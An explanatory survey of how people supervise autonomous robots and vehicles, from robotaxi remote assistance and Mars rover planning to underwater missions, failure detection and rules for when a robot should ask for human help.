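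All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. This safeguard is more convincing when the car can check the advice itself, for example by checking whether a suggested path is free of obstacles. If the car asks a person what a sign means because its software can't tell, it may not recognise a wrong answer. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car's own checks did not prevent the manoeuvre. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an outdated picture or lacked a US driving licence.

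Stopping until somebody answers is also less safe on a street than in a laboratory, because a stopped car may keep an ambulance from reaching somebody even if its own passengers are safe. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes incidents in San Francisco in which Waymo cars stalled, ran out of battery or had to be towed. In July 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews and backing up intersections.

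### Germany's technical supervisor

German law distinguishes supervising a driverless vehicle from driving it remotely. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" (*Technische Aufsicht*) is available. This person can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the automated driving function, but does not steer and doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

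Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line. Because this would break a traffic rule, the car has to put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if it doesn't endanger traffic. They must also deactivate the driving function without delay if the car signals that this is necessary.

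Germany regulates remote driving separately, under an ordinance that took effect in December 2025 for a five-year trial. It covers people who steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle from a control station. The law treats them as drivers, with a driver's duties, so they have to follow the traffic continuously, while a technical supervisor can wait for the vehicle to report a problem.

Under this distinction, a Tesla employee steering a car at 10 miles an hour would be a remote driver. May Mobility's assistants are closer to technical supervisors when they approve a choice the vehicle proposes. The comparison covers only the work these people do, because American companies operate under different laws on approval and liability.

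### Where task-level control goes wrong

An operator who assigns a task also relies on the robot's choice of steps. Suppose the underwater inspection robot receives the command "inspect weld 14". It swims to the weld, photographs it and reports success, but it has not brushed off the barnacles, so the pictures show no steel. If nobody listed a clean weld as a condition for taking the photograph, a planner like Justin's would accept this plan as correct. A language model might include the brushing without being given that condition, but it could also leave it out for reasons that are harder to trace. The operator can catch the mistake by checking the steps before the robot starts or the photographs afterwards, but not from a "task complete" message alone.

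Long tasks also provide more opportunities for failure. If each of ten steps succeeds 98% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

of the time. Allowing one retry per step raises this to 99.6% if the robot notices every failure, but only to about 90% if it notices half of them. Spot's second attempt was therefore more than a convenience. A robot that can recognise its own failures can take on longer tasks before it needs a person.

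A sensible command can be wrong if the operator relies on old information. The operator may choose "brush weld 14" while looking at a picture taken before the current pushed a loose net across the weld. Justin's outlines help an operator notice when the robot has misjudged where an object is, but they can't show changes since the picture was taken. The robot therefore needs to check the conditions for a task before starting it, and again before any step that would be hard to undo.

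A list of options can also leave out the right one. Justin's software first collects every action that its templates allow for the objects around the robot, which may include picking up something far too heavy. It then removes actions that are not on an approved list and calculates how many steps each remaining action would need. Finally, it applies filters set by the control team, which can hide actions that need too many steps or involve objects too far away.

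If the limit is four steps but making a smoking unit safe takes five, that action won't appear in the astronaut's list of possible actions. The list can also contain impossible actions. To save time, the software doesn't calculate the movements until the astronaut chooses an action, so the list may include fetching a container that the arm can't reach. This error is easier to deal with than a missing action, because the robot detects it as soon as it tries to plan the movement.

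Direct control lets the operator do something the robot's list of options leaves out, which is one reason the astronauts' request for it was sensible. A remote assistant who can't drive needs at least a way to reject every option and explain what is missing. Engineers could use these explanations to improve the robot's later proposals. They should be more careful with approvals, because an operator may accept a bad plan without examining it, and a robot that learns from approvals would then treat that plan as a good example.

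## What is left to the person who only sets or changes the mission?

In mission adaptation, the operator gets involved only at a few chosen moments. Beyerer and colleagues call this "selective" contact. Contact may be scheduled, such as the daily radio contact with a Mars rover. The robot may also start it because it has found something or needs help, or the operator may start it because of news that affects the mission.

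Suppose a ship has lost a container, and an underwater vehicle without a cable has to search one square kilometre of seabed for it. The operator can set seven things before the dive and change any of them later.

| Setting | Before the dive | Possible change during the dive |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Map the area and photograph possible containers | Look for a second container too |
| Order of goals | Finish the map, then take photographs | Photograph object 7 first |
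| Areas to avoid | 100 metres either side of a pipeline | Also avoid a new fishing net |
| Time and energy | Surface by 18:00 with 20% of the battery left | Surface by 16:00 because of a storm |
| Acceptable risk | Stay 5 metres above the seabed | Go down to 3 metres over object 7 |
| Reports | Every 30 minutes and after every find | After finds only |
| Stopping | Surface after a leak or three hours without contact | Surface now |

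### One change of plan during a dive

The vehicle travels back and forth in parallel lanes and maps the seabed with sonar. The ship is 3 kilometres away, so a message takes 2 seconds to arrive, and the acoustic link carries 1,000 bits a second. *CoExploration for Adaptive AUV Survey*, by Lindzey, Jakuba and colleagues, describes a compact format that can fit 64 map cells into 80 bytes. Even in this format, a complete map with cells one metre wide would take almost three hours to send. With cells 16 metres wide it would take 39 seconds, but averaging the height across each cell would hide a container 12 metres long.

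The vehicle therefore has to detect anything unusual by itself. Its software finds a raised patch on the flat seabed, labels it object 7, and sends its position with a detailed map of the surrounding 32 by 32 metres. This takes about 10 seconds. The operator sees straight edges, finds no known wreck on the chart, and tells the vehicle to photograph object 7 before finishing the map.

The vehicle has 60% of its battery left and has to keep 20% in reserve. Finishing the map would use 30% and the journey back 8%. That leaves 2%, but the photographs need 6%. The operator's message, which didn't have to mention the battery, put the photographs first, so the vehicle takes them and then skips about 13% of the remaining lanes. Under the original order, it would have finished the map and had too little energy for the photographs.

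Lindzey and colleagues did something similar at sea in 2022, when they used a vehicle called NUI to look for two sunken cars. To follow up a find, scientists usually have to recover the vehicle, study its data and plan another dive. NUI sent its sonar map to the ship by sound, and the operators spotted a bump and ordered a camera survey across it during the same dive. They requested a picture taken when NUI should have been passing over the car, saw a hint of something in one corner, and worked back through earlier pictures until they found the car.

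The link worked badly at first because the ship was too far to one side, so NUI had to move closer to send a usable map. One of the requested pictures never arrived. Pilots also steered NUI by hand through a hair-thin optical fibre for part of the dive, so the mission was not fully cableless.

### Why a short message can be enough

In *NemeSys*, Abdullah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) designed a 100-bit message for changing an underwater vehicle's mission. Four bits identify a pattern of movement, such as a circle, a spiral or a search in parallel lanes. Up to six 8-bit numbers supply the details, which for a search in lanes are the speed, depth, lane length, lane spacing and number of laps. Most of the remaining bits mark the message's start and end or let the vehicle correct up to two wrong bits.

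Such a short message is enough only because the vehicle already has a dictionary of patterns and the software to turn each one into waypoints and movements. To photograph object 7, it also needs a list of its finds, an estimate of its position, and a way to predict how much energy each plan will use. Beyerer and colleagues similarly say that an autonomous robot needs a digital model of itself, its actions and its surroundings, so that it can calculate whether an action will bring it closer to its goal.

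The operator can ask only for what the message dictionary contains. Four bits allow 16 patterns, and 8 bits allow 256 values, so a depth setting that covers 0 to 100 metres has steps of about 40 centimetres. The operator could not ask for a photograph of the side with the serial number. *Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks*, by Schneider and Schmidt, addresses part of this problem with a compressed message language that engineers can reconfigure when they need new commands.

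A message can also fail to have the intended effect even if it arrives intact. If the vehicle's estimate of its position has drifted by 20 metres, the vehicle may photograph empty sand instead of its target. In Lindzey and colleagues' work, operators corrected NUI's drift by hand, which took expertise.

Abdullah and colleagues showed that their vehicle can act on short messages, but they did not show that the messages would reach it. In simulation and in a water tank, software passed the commands straight to the vehicle's computer. In tests in freshwater springs, the vehicle ran a stored script. The replanning time they report, less than 50 milliseconds, is for a single waypoint. A circle with 36 waypoints took up to 1.62 seconds, which is still fast enough for a change of mission.

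Operators have much less control over some underwater vehicles. In *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025), the only command the operator can send by sound is to abort the mission. Even that command may not arrive, so a vehicle must be able to handle faults without an operator, as *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) argues.

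### A day's work on Mars

The operators of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used to set a fixed time for every activity in each Martian day's commands. Because they couldn't know exactly how long an activity would take or how cold the motors would be, they left generous margins, which wasted the rover's time and energy.

Since October 2023, the rover has made its own schedule. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) describes the system, which NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory developed. The team sends a list of activities, marks some as optional, and specifies which depend on others. The rover decides when to wake, sleep, heat its motors and start each activity. While awake, it revises the schedule every hour, and also when an activity fails or ends unexpectedly early or late.

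By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. Over more than 300 sols, the rover completed 96% of the optional activities, which added about 7.7% to its other work. No fault had forced the team to return to the old method. But this planner is a conventional program, and engineers began a two-year test campaign before they relied on it. Its success shows that people can safely delegate a schedule, but it is weaker evidence that they can safely delegate one to a learned planner.

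The team also leaves much of the steering to the rover. People choose the destination, mark zones that the rover must not enter, and limit how far it may tilt and how much its wheels may slip. The rover's AutoNav software then finds a way around obstacles. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of the driving has been autonomous. However, its breakdown by driving mode shows that the rover drove 75% of the distance in the mode in which it avoids obstacles itself, and 23% straight along a path from Earth. On 19 June 2025, the rover drove a record 411.7 metres in one sol, steering itself for all but about 9 metres.

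Uncertainty about the rover's position used to limit how far it could drive between contacts. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the rover's estimate of its position could be off by up to 35 metres after a long drive. If the rover calculated that it might be too close to a hazard, it stopped and waited for instructions, which could take a day or more. Since February 2026, it has been able to compare its own pictures with a map made from orbit and find its position to within 25 centimetres in about two minutes.

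The rover can also choose what to study. After a drive, it often has hours of daylight left before anyone on Earth has seen the new location. Software called AEGIS takes a picture, finds rocks in it, and ranks them by properties the science team has chosen in advance, such as size, brightness and distance. The rover then fires a laser at the top-ranked target to analyse its composition. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that during one 83-sol drive, AEGIS selected 56 targets and people selected another 56.

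AEGIS also runs on NASA's older Curiosity rover, where it chose the kind of target scientists preferred more than 93% of the time in its first year, according to JPL. Pointing the instrument blindly would have hit such a target about 24% of the time. By 11 May 2026, the software had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance.

Selective contact can still involve a lot of human work. A team of up to 60 engineers controls and maintains Perseverance's wheels, arm and sampling equipment. Contact with the rover is brief, but people spend much of the time between contacts studying its data and preparing the next plan.

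### Two drives planned by a generative model

Human planners normally plot Perseverance's route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For the drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, Anthropic's Claude, a vision-language model, placed the waypoints instead. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that the model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

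Before sending the commands, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the kind of data a rover reports about itself, to make sure the commands would work with the rover's software. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and checked the route for hazards.

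The engineers also reviewed the route and made only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that the model had not received showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers divided the route into shorter segments there. A simulation based only on the orbital data could have missed the same detail, which is a good reason to have people check a plan against information the planner lacked.

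These drives changed the human's job from drawing a route to checking one. The model ran on Earth, so the rover itself did not become more autonomous. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect using the model this way to halve the planning time. Two drives are too few to confirm that estimate, and the saving will depend on how long a careful review takes.

### From a playbook to ordinary language

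Operators need a way to delegate a mission without describing every step. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed one in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). Their system, Playbook, is named after a sports team's book of plays. The players have practised each play, so the coach only has to call its name.

In Playbook, the operator and the machine share a model that divides each play into smaller tasks. A play called "inspect wreck" might consist of approaching the wreck, circling it and taking photographs. A busy operator can call the play and leave everything else to the software, while one who has time or doubts can add instructions, such as to approach from the north and stay away from the mast. The software checks whether a plan can meet these instructions and fills in the rest. The 100-bit messages for underwater vehicles are like small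 plays with up to six blanks.

However, somebody has to write the plays in advance. A language model can make this less restrictive by combining existing skills in response to an ordinary request. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Stanford and Caltech with a Unitree G1 humanoid. A general vision-language model, OpenAI's GPT Astra, calls skills from a library for walking to a place, picking up objects, putting them down and opening drawers. HomeBody does not use the separate learned model that many other humanoids have between the model that reasons and the controller that moves the body.

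The robot first explores the kitchen and stores pictures and measurements, which the model uses to build a virtual copy of the room. A person then gives the robot a task. In one demonstration, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out "the bad carton". The medicine was out of sight, and the person didn't say where it was. The robot used its stored pictures to find the right drawer, opened it, handed over the medicine and threw away the carton. In another demonstration, it gathered coffee bags and discarded spoiled milk and juice.

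The robot had no training in this kitchen. Two demonstrations in one room show that a general model can turn a vague request into a working plan, but not how often it will succeed in other homes.

A language model can do part of the planning and a separate optimiser the rest. In *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a spacecraft operator gives a command in ordinary language, the system fills in the missing parts of the mission step by step, and the optimiser then calculates a path that respects the physical constraints. In a test with 1,000 cases and no language model, about 95% of the calculations succeeded when the system proposed sensible waypoints and the optimiser could adjust them. This is evidence that the path planning works, but not that the system understands commands correctly.

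### Goals that the robot meets in the wrong way

A robot can follow its settings correctly and still do something its operators didn't want. Scientists want Perseverance to find bedrock, and its standard AEGIS profile looks for pale targets because bedrock is usually lighter than the loose soil around it. In places with few rocks, the software sometimes selects pale soil instead. This mistake does little harm, because measurements of soil are also useful.

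The same kind of mistake can do more harm in a home. "The bad carton" may mean the one that is past its date, the one that is leaking, or the one that somebody dislikes. A robot can reduce this risk by stating its plan before it acts, such as "I will throw away the open milk carton and keep the orange juice." This works better than repeating the request because it shows the operator how the robot has interpreted it.

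*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) presents a language model that explains planned rover routes to people who don't know how the planning system works. The explanation has to be based on the plan the robot will carry out. An explanation based on the operator's request may sound right even when the plan is wrong. For the underwater vehicle, a restatement could be as short as "object 7 first, last lanes dropped", which would let the operator see what the vehicle will skip because of the new priority.

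### Skills that fail outside familiar conditions

A planner may have information about which skills a robot has, but not about when each skill stops working reliably. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up cartons and succeeds 95% of the time when they are dry, but only 40% of the time when they are wet. If the planner uses the 95% rate for each of four cartons, it calculates an 81% chance of moving all four without a failure. If one carton is wet, the actual chance is 34%.

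HomeBody's skills report their results to the model, which can then choose a different action. This is useful after a harmless failure, such as missing a drawer handle, but too late if the robot has dropped a glass bottle. The model needs to know how likely a skill is to succeed before calling it, so the robot must be able to estimate its own competence.

People can misjudge a robot's limits in the same way. In autumn 2024, Perseverance's planners expected an easy climb up the Summerland Trail slope, which looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The surface was so loose that the wheels had very little grip, and many drives stopped early. The planners eventually found a less slippery route where rocks showed through the soil, and had the rover drive partly sideways and backwards.

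*Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a learned model that uses camera images to predict slip on ground the rover has not yet reached. Engineers ran it on a test vehicle with the same wheels and suspension as Perseverance. On pictures from Mars, it marked sand ripples as hazardous and flat bedrock as safe. People set the highest hazard that the rover may cross, and the software stops the drive if the prediction exceeds that limit. The limit works only as well as the model predicts slip, so the rover still needs to measure how much its wheels are slipping.

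### Finding errors late

If the operator hears from a robot every T hours, an error that begins at a random moment goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, even if the next report reveals it. The underwater vehicle loses about 15 minutes to a wrong sonar setting if it reports every half hour, and about 12 hours if it reports once a day. More frequent reports reduce the loss but use more bandwidth and more of the operator's time. It is often better for the robot to report as soon as something departs from the plan.

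Simulation can catch some errors before the robot starts, but it can't reveal loose soil that nobody included in the model. Hard limits help when the robot meets such soil. On Summerland Trail, slip limits stopped the drives before the rover could dig itself in deeper. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap on Mars in 2009 and never got out.

AEGIS is subject to two layers of such limits. It rejects targets that would require pointing the instrument too close to the Sun or firing the laser at the rover, and the rover's main software then checks every command again. Francis and colleagues report that by September 2024, no AEGIS command on Perseverance had failed the second check.

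Limits also have drawbacks. AutoNav originally refused slopes steeper than 16 degrees, and for about two months in 2024, steep or rocky ground prevented the rover from using it at all. Engineers later raised the limit after testing the change in simulations. On another stretch, drives kept stopping because the ground was too featureless for the rover's cameras to track its movement. Maimone and colleagues describe how planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful position check every 20 metres. The planners, not an automatic rule, decided to take that risk, because they knew the rover could free itself after driving that far without making progress and the ground seemed firm.

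### What the robot can learn from a changed mission

A robot learns little about how to move from a new priority or a task command, but a new priority does show what people care about. Lindzey and colleagues describe an earlier underwater system that uses this information. The vehicle sorts what it sees on the seabed into categories and sends a highly compressed map to the surface. Operators indicate the parts that interest them, and the vehicle plans its next path accordingly. Researchers have tried the system on a coral reef.

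On Mars, the operators still do most of this learning. One drive ended with the rover on a slope and its camera facing the Sun, and AEGIS found hardly any targets in the picture. The operators noticed the problem and pointed the camera away from the west on the following days, but the software didn't learn to avoid it.

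## How is it decided when control changes hands?

A robot that works alone for hours has to detect when it needs human help. Otherwise the operator would have to watch it all the time, and its autonomy would save them little work. Beyerer and colleagues therefore want the robot to assess its own competence continuously. When this competence analysis shows that it needs help, the robot proposes a suitable degree of autonomy, and the operator decides which degree to use.

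### What the robot has to check

The analysis compares the difficulty of the task with the robot's skills. It also considers the robot's current state, the actions available to it and the rules it has to follow. For example, a rescue robot that is good at climbing stairs may be unable to climb a particular staircase because a motor has overheated, or forbidden to because the fire brigade has closed the upper floor.

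Beyerer and colleagues suggest combining these factors in a weighted function, but they give no weights. Prohibitions have to work as a veto, because in a plain weighted sum a high score for skill could outweigh them.

In one example, a scouting robot on a rescue mission loses autonomy as it moves from open ground into collapsed buildings, because it is less competent there. Its autonomy may rise and fall several more times before the mission ends.

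The robot may need help at any of seven stages of a task. The examples in the table are for a robot searching a damaged building.

| Stage | Possible problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the task | The robot can't understand it | Its map has no "east wing" |
| Analysing the task | The task is forbidden or beyond its abilities | The wing is outside the permitted area |
| Planning | It can't or may not make a plan | The map shows no way in |
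| Checking the plan | A step is impossible or forbidden | The route crosses a gap that is too wide |
| Checking the conditions for a step | It can't make sense of the situation, or may not start | Dust hides the floor |
| Carrying out the step | It can't or may not complete the action | A door jams half open |
| Checking the result | It can't judge the result, or the result differs from the plan | The camera covered only half the room |

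Problems are usually easier to solve at the early stages. When a robot asks what "east wing" means, it hasn't moved yet, but by the time it reaches a jammed door, it may be blocking the only way out.

Beyerer and colleagues also want separate checks for ethical and legal problems. Suppose the robot finds several injured people and can't carry them all. Even if it is almost certain that it can bring any one of them to safety, its competence doesn't determine whom to take first. They want the robot to recognise such a situation and immediately inform the mission's commanders, who then decide by established criteria. The legal check would look for problems such as violations of privacy or property rights, or unclear liability.

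Beyerer and colleagues write that in 2021 the components they propose were largely beyond the state of research and technology, and that robots had no built-in way of monitoring their own competence. People judged it from experience, with few standard criteria. Since then, researchers have made the most visible progress on estimating whether the robot will succeed.

### When asking is worth the trouble

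A robot that asks for help whenever it has any doubt would be exhausting to supervise. It should ask only if the help is worth more than the interruption. Let p be the robot's chance of success alone, q its chance with help, C the cost of a failure and h the cost of asking, including the time spent waiting. Acting alone then costs (1 − p)C on average, and asking costs (1 − q)C + h. The robot should ask if

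(q − p)C > h

With p = 0.90, q = 0.98, C = 100 and h = 5, the help is worth 8, more than h, so the robot asks. If a poor link lowers q to 0.93, the help is worth only 3, less than h, and the robot acts alone even though the operator could still improve its chances. Beyerer and colleagues similarly advise that it can be better to keep the robot's autonomy high when low bandwidth or a long delay prevents useful intervention, even if the person is more competent. But if a failure is ten times as serious (C = 1,000), help over the same poor link is worth 30, and the robot should ask.

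The rule leaves out a third option, which is to stop and do nothing. It also doesn't apply to decisions that a robot has no authority to make, such as whom to rescue first. The robot has to ask about those, regardless of the value of p.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a robot that has just failed at something. The robot can act on its own diagnosis of the fault, or ask a person one question first. If the diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs in the paper's example are

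acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time should ask, because asking carries a loss of 5.4 and acting a loss of 7.0. At 80% it should act, because acting then carries a loss of 3.0 and asking 4.8. The break-even point is 59%, but it depends heavily on the loss assigned to a question, which is 3 in this example. If that loss is 1, the robot should ask whenever its diagnoses are right less than 82% of the time. If it is 6, the robot should ask only below 24%, and if it is 10, it should never ask.

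Here p describes the robot's ability to diagnose the fault, so a robot that is bad at diagnosis should ask for help even if a better program could easily identify the fault from the same sensor data.

*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measures human and robot time in experiments where a robot practised tasks and could ask a person to reset the scene. A reset took 8.8 seconds of the person's time, and each success took about 50 seconds of robot time. If human and robot time are valued equally, the robot should ask for a reset only if a fresh start would raise its chance of success by more than 8.8/50, or about 18 percentage points. If human time is valued three times as highly, the gain must exceed 53 points. So far, this rule has been checked only offline, on recorded attempts.

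The value of q depends on who is at the controls. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to predict when help would be useful, using data on how helpful past interventions had been and how much progress the robot had made alone. They tested the policy in simulation, with users of different skill levels, and then with people and a physical robot. It reduced unnecessary alerts and gave novices better support without making experts perform worse. This approach is closer to the rule than estimating only p, because even when the robot is likely to fail, calling a person is useful only if that person can help.

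### How a robot estimates its chances

The simplest estimate of p is the share of earlier attempts that succeeded, but it takes many attempts to be sure that p is high. With q = 0.98, C = 100 and h = 5, the robot should act alone only if p is at least 0.93. After 20 successes in 20 attempts, p could still plausibly be as low as 0.86. The robot would need 42 successes in a row, all under conditions like the present ones, for us to be 95% sure that p exceeds 0.93.

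A quicker way is to measure disagreement within an ensemble. The ensemble can be several models, as in ThriftyDAgger, or one model queried in several ways. However, models that learned from similar data can all make the same mistake. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) asked a language model the same question 20 times with different examples in the prompt. In some scenarios it never chose the correct option, so the ensemble gave that option a probability of zero. The method also needed 20 times as much computing.

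Disagreement can also be harmless, as when a policy that has learned to pass a vase on either side proposes left once and right the next time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that looks for inconsistency over time, because a robot that plans to go left and then switches to right halfway there may hit the vase.

Novelty detection compares the current sensor data with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The alarm depends on how unfamiliar the data are rather than how difficult the situation is, so new wallpaper may trigger it without affecting the task, while a slippery floor that looks like every other floor won't trigger it. A novelty score therefore isn't a probability of failure, and engineers have to find out separately how the two are related.

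### KnowNo and what it guarantees

Language models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, deals with this by checking the model's confidence against cases with known answers. Ren and colleagues used it in KnowNo, a system for robots that plan with a language model.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. Beforehand, the researchers have done the same for 400 other scenarios and recorded a score for each:

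s = 1 − f(correct option)

Each score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the option people marked as correct, so a high score means the model did badly. If the target is a success rate of 85%, the basic method sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 341st as its limit. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, both remain, and the robot asks the person which one they mean. If only one option remains, the robot acts.

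In at least 85% of new scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the 400, the options the robot keeps will include the correct one. If the person always answers correctly, the robot therefore chooses a correct plan at least 85% of the time. Ren and colleagues made the limit slightly stricter, so that the 85% guarantee holds with 99% probability for the particular set of scenarios they collected. For tasks with several steps, they scored the whole sequence by the correct step in which the robot was least confident.

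The guarantee holds even with a poor language model. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two options on the list, whatever they contained, but the system still met its target by asking for help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for a better model.

KnowNo's 85% guarantee is an average over all scenarios, including those where the robot asks for help. If the robot asks in 67% of scenarios and all its errors fall in the other 33%, it could be wrong in 45% of the cases where it acts alone (15/33), and the guarantee would still hold. Engineers therefore can't use 0.85 as p in the ask-for-help rule. KnowNo also treats all errors alike, whether the robot puts metal in the microwave or a block on the wrong side of a bowl.

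The guarantee does not cover the robot's movements either. In tests with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo produced a correct plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, it completed 51%. The guarantee also assumes that the text describing the scene mentions every relevant object. If the camera software misses the metal bowl, nothing prompts the robot to ask for help.

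Guaranteeing a success rate can also require a lot of human help. In a test of KnowNo where a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, the target success rate was 75% and the robot achieved 74%. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials, so the person could rarely leave. This was still an improvement on a simpler method with the same planning success, where the robot asked at 72% of the steps and in every trial.

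### Detecting that a learned policy is failing

KnowNo decides before each step of a plan whether to ask a human for help. A vision-language-action model can also fail mid-movement, when there is no list of options to choose from. SAFE, a 2025 method, looks for signs of failure inside the model. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) explains how SAFE works and where it fails.

At every time step t, SAFE reads the model's hidden state h_t, the numbers that the network computes just before it chooses an action. A small second network turns them into a risk score:

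r_t = f(h_t)

Engineers train this network on recorded runs they labelled as successes or failures. They then use successful runs to set a limit δ_t for each moment of the task, and the robot raises an alarm when the score r_t exceeds δ_t. The limit varies because the score may normally be higher at some moments, such as when the gripper closes.

As with KnowNo, the limits are reliable only if the new conditions resemble the old ones. Clutter, different lighting or a reworded instruction can shift all the scores. SAFECAST therefore adds runs with distracting objects and rephrased instructions to the data. Rajaprakash and colleagues tested both methods on a real robot arm under changed conditions. They used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with false alarms and missed failures. SAFECAST raised the F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 for the π0 policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 for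 a variant, π0-FAST.

These gains look less impressive beside a detector that calls every run a failure. In the same tests, it would have had an F1 score of 0.73 for π0 and 0.77 for π0-FAST, because more than half of the runs failed. Such a detector would be useless, so the comparison partly shows a weakness of the F1 score. The scores are also averages over nine alarm settings, and a well-chosen setting could do better. Even so, an operator shouldn't yet rely on these alarms in unfamiliar conditions.

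The timing of an alarm matters as much as its accuracy, because a remote operator needs it early enough to cover the link delay and the time it takes to get ready to drive. In *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers went through recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong, for example by missing the object or getting stuck. They then tested how well a detector could find that moment.

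### Switching by the person, the robot or both

Estimates of competence are useful only if they lead to a change of control at the right time. The decision to switch can be left to the operator, to the robot's software, or to both. In mixed-initiative control, both can start a switch and override each other. A busy operator may not notice that the robot is stuck, and the software may not recognise what the operator is trying to do.

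Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, compared these arrangements for a wheeled robot that could either drive itself or follow a joystick. Their software continually compared the robot's forward speed with the speed that an ideal planner would choose. It smoothed the difference, e, to avoid reacting to brief hesitations:

E_t = 0.06e_t + 0.94E_{t−1}

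When E exceeded 0.07 metres a second, the software switched control between the person and the robot. The researchers found these values by replaying recordings of earlier operators and looking for the settings that best reproduced when people had switched. A robot that stands still has an e of 0.1, so E passes the limit after 20 readings. The software didn't switch while the robot was reversing, because whoever was driving was probably trying to get out of a tight spot.

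This test is much simpler than the ask-for-help rule. The software measures how badly the current driver is doing and assumes the other will do better.

In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. At some points the researchers disturbed the robot's laser scanner, and at others they gave the operator puzzles about rotated objects. In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot through a university building in a mock rescue mission. They had to find hazard signs, survivors (toy meerkats) and dead victims (teddy bears). Workload is the score on the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

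| Who could switch | Time in simulation | Workload in simulation | Time with real robot | Workload with real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (direct control only) | Not compared | Not compared | 366 seconds | 38.9 |
| Operator | 419 seconds | 43.6 | 328 seconds | 25.9 |
| Software | 392 seconds | 28.9 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Either | 374 seconds | 33.2 | 350 seconds | 29.9 |

In the simulation, operators were fastest when both they and the software could switch control. However, the same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Operators reported the lowest workload when only the software could switch, perhaps because they had one fewer decision to make. The software switched about 3 times per run, whereas operators who could switch did so about 10 times. Those who switched often when only they could do so also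 switched often when the software could too, so many of their switches were probably habit.

With the real robot, the advantage of mixed initiative disappeared. Operators who could switch by themselves were significantly faster than those who had only direct control. Mixed-initiative times fell between the two and didn't differ reliably from either. The study was small and may have missed a real difference, but Chiou and colleagues also saw why the software helped less outside the simulation.

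### Conflicts over control

Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or manoeuvred slowly past a box in a doorway. The software detected only that the robot was making no progress towards its goal, so it switched to autonomous driving. The operator switched back, and a little later the software took over again. Control changed 15 times per run under mixed initiative, where both the operator and the software could switch, compared with 9 times when only the operator could. Participants said they generally trusted the software but sometimes found it intrusive. Runs with more switches by the software took longer, although the software may have taken over more often from people who were already struggling.

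Noise can also make control switch back and forth. Suppose a robot asks for help whenever its estimate of p falls below 0.93, and the estimate wavers between 0.92 and 0.94. It would hand over control and take it back every few seconds. Engineers can prevent this with two limits, as in ThriftyDAgger. The robot might ask for help below 0.93 but take back control only above 0.97. A minimum time between switches also helps.

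Neither remedy resolves a disagreement about what the robot should do. Chiou and colleagues' software already waited a couple of seconds after each switch, but reading a sign took longer than that. The software needs information about the operator to avoid the conflict.

Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021), in *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, added a webcam that estimated which way the operator's head was turned. If the operator looked away from the screen, the robot drove itself. This fixed a fault in the earlier software, which could hand control to an operator who was busy with another task.

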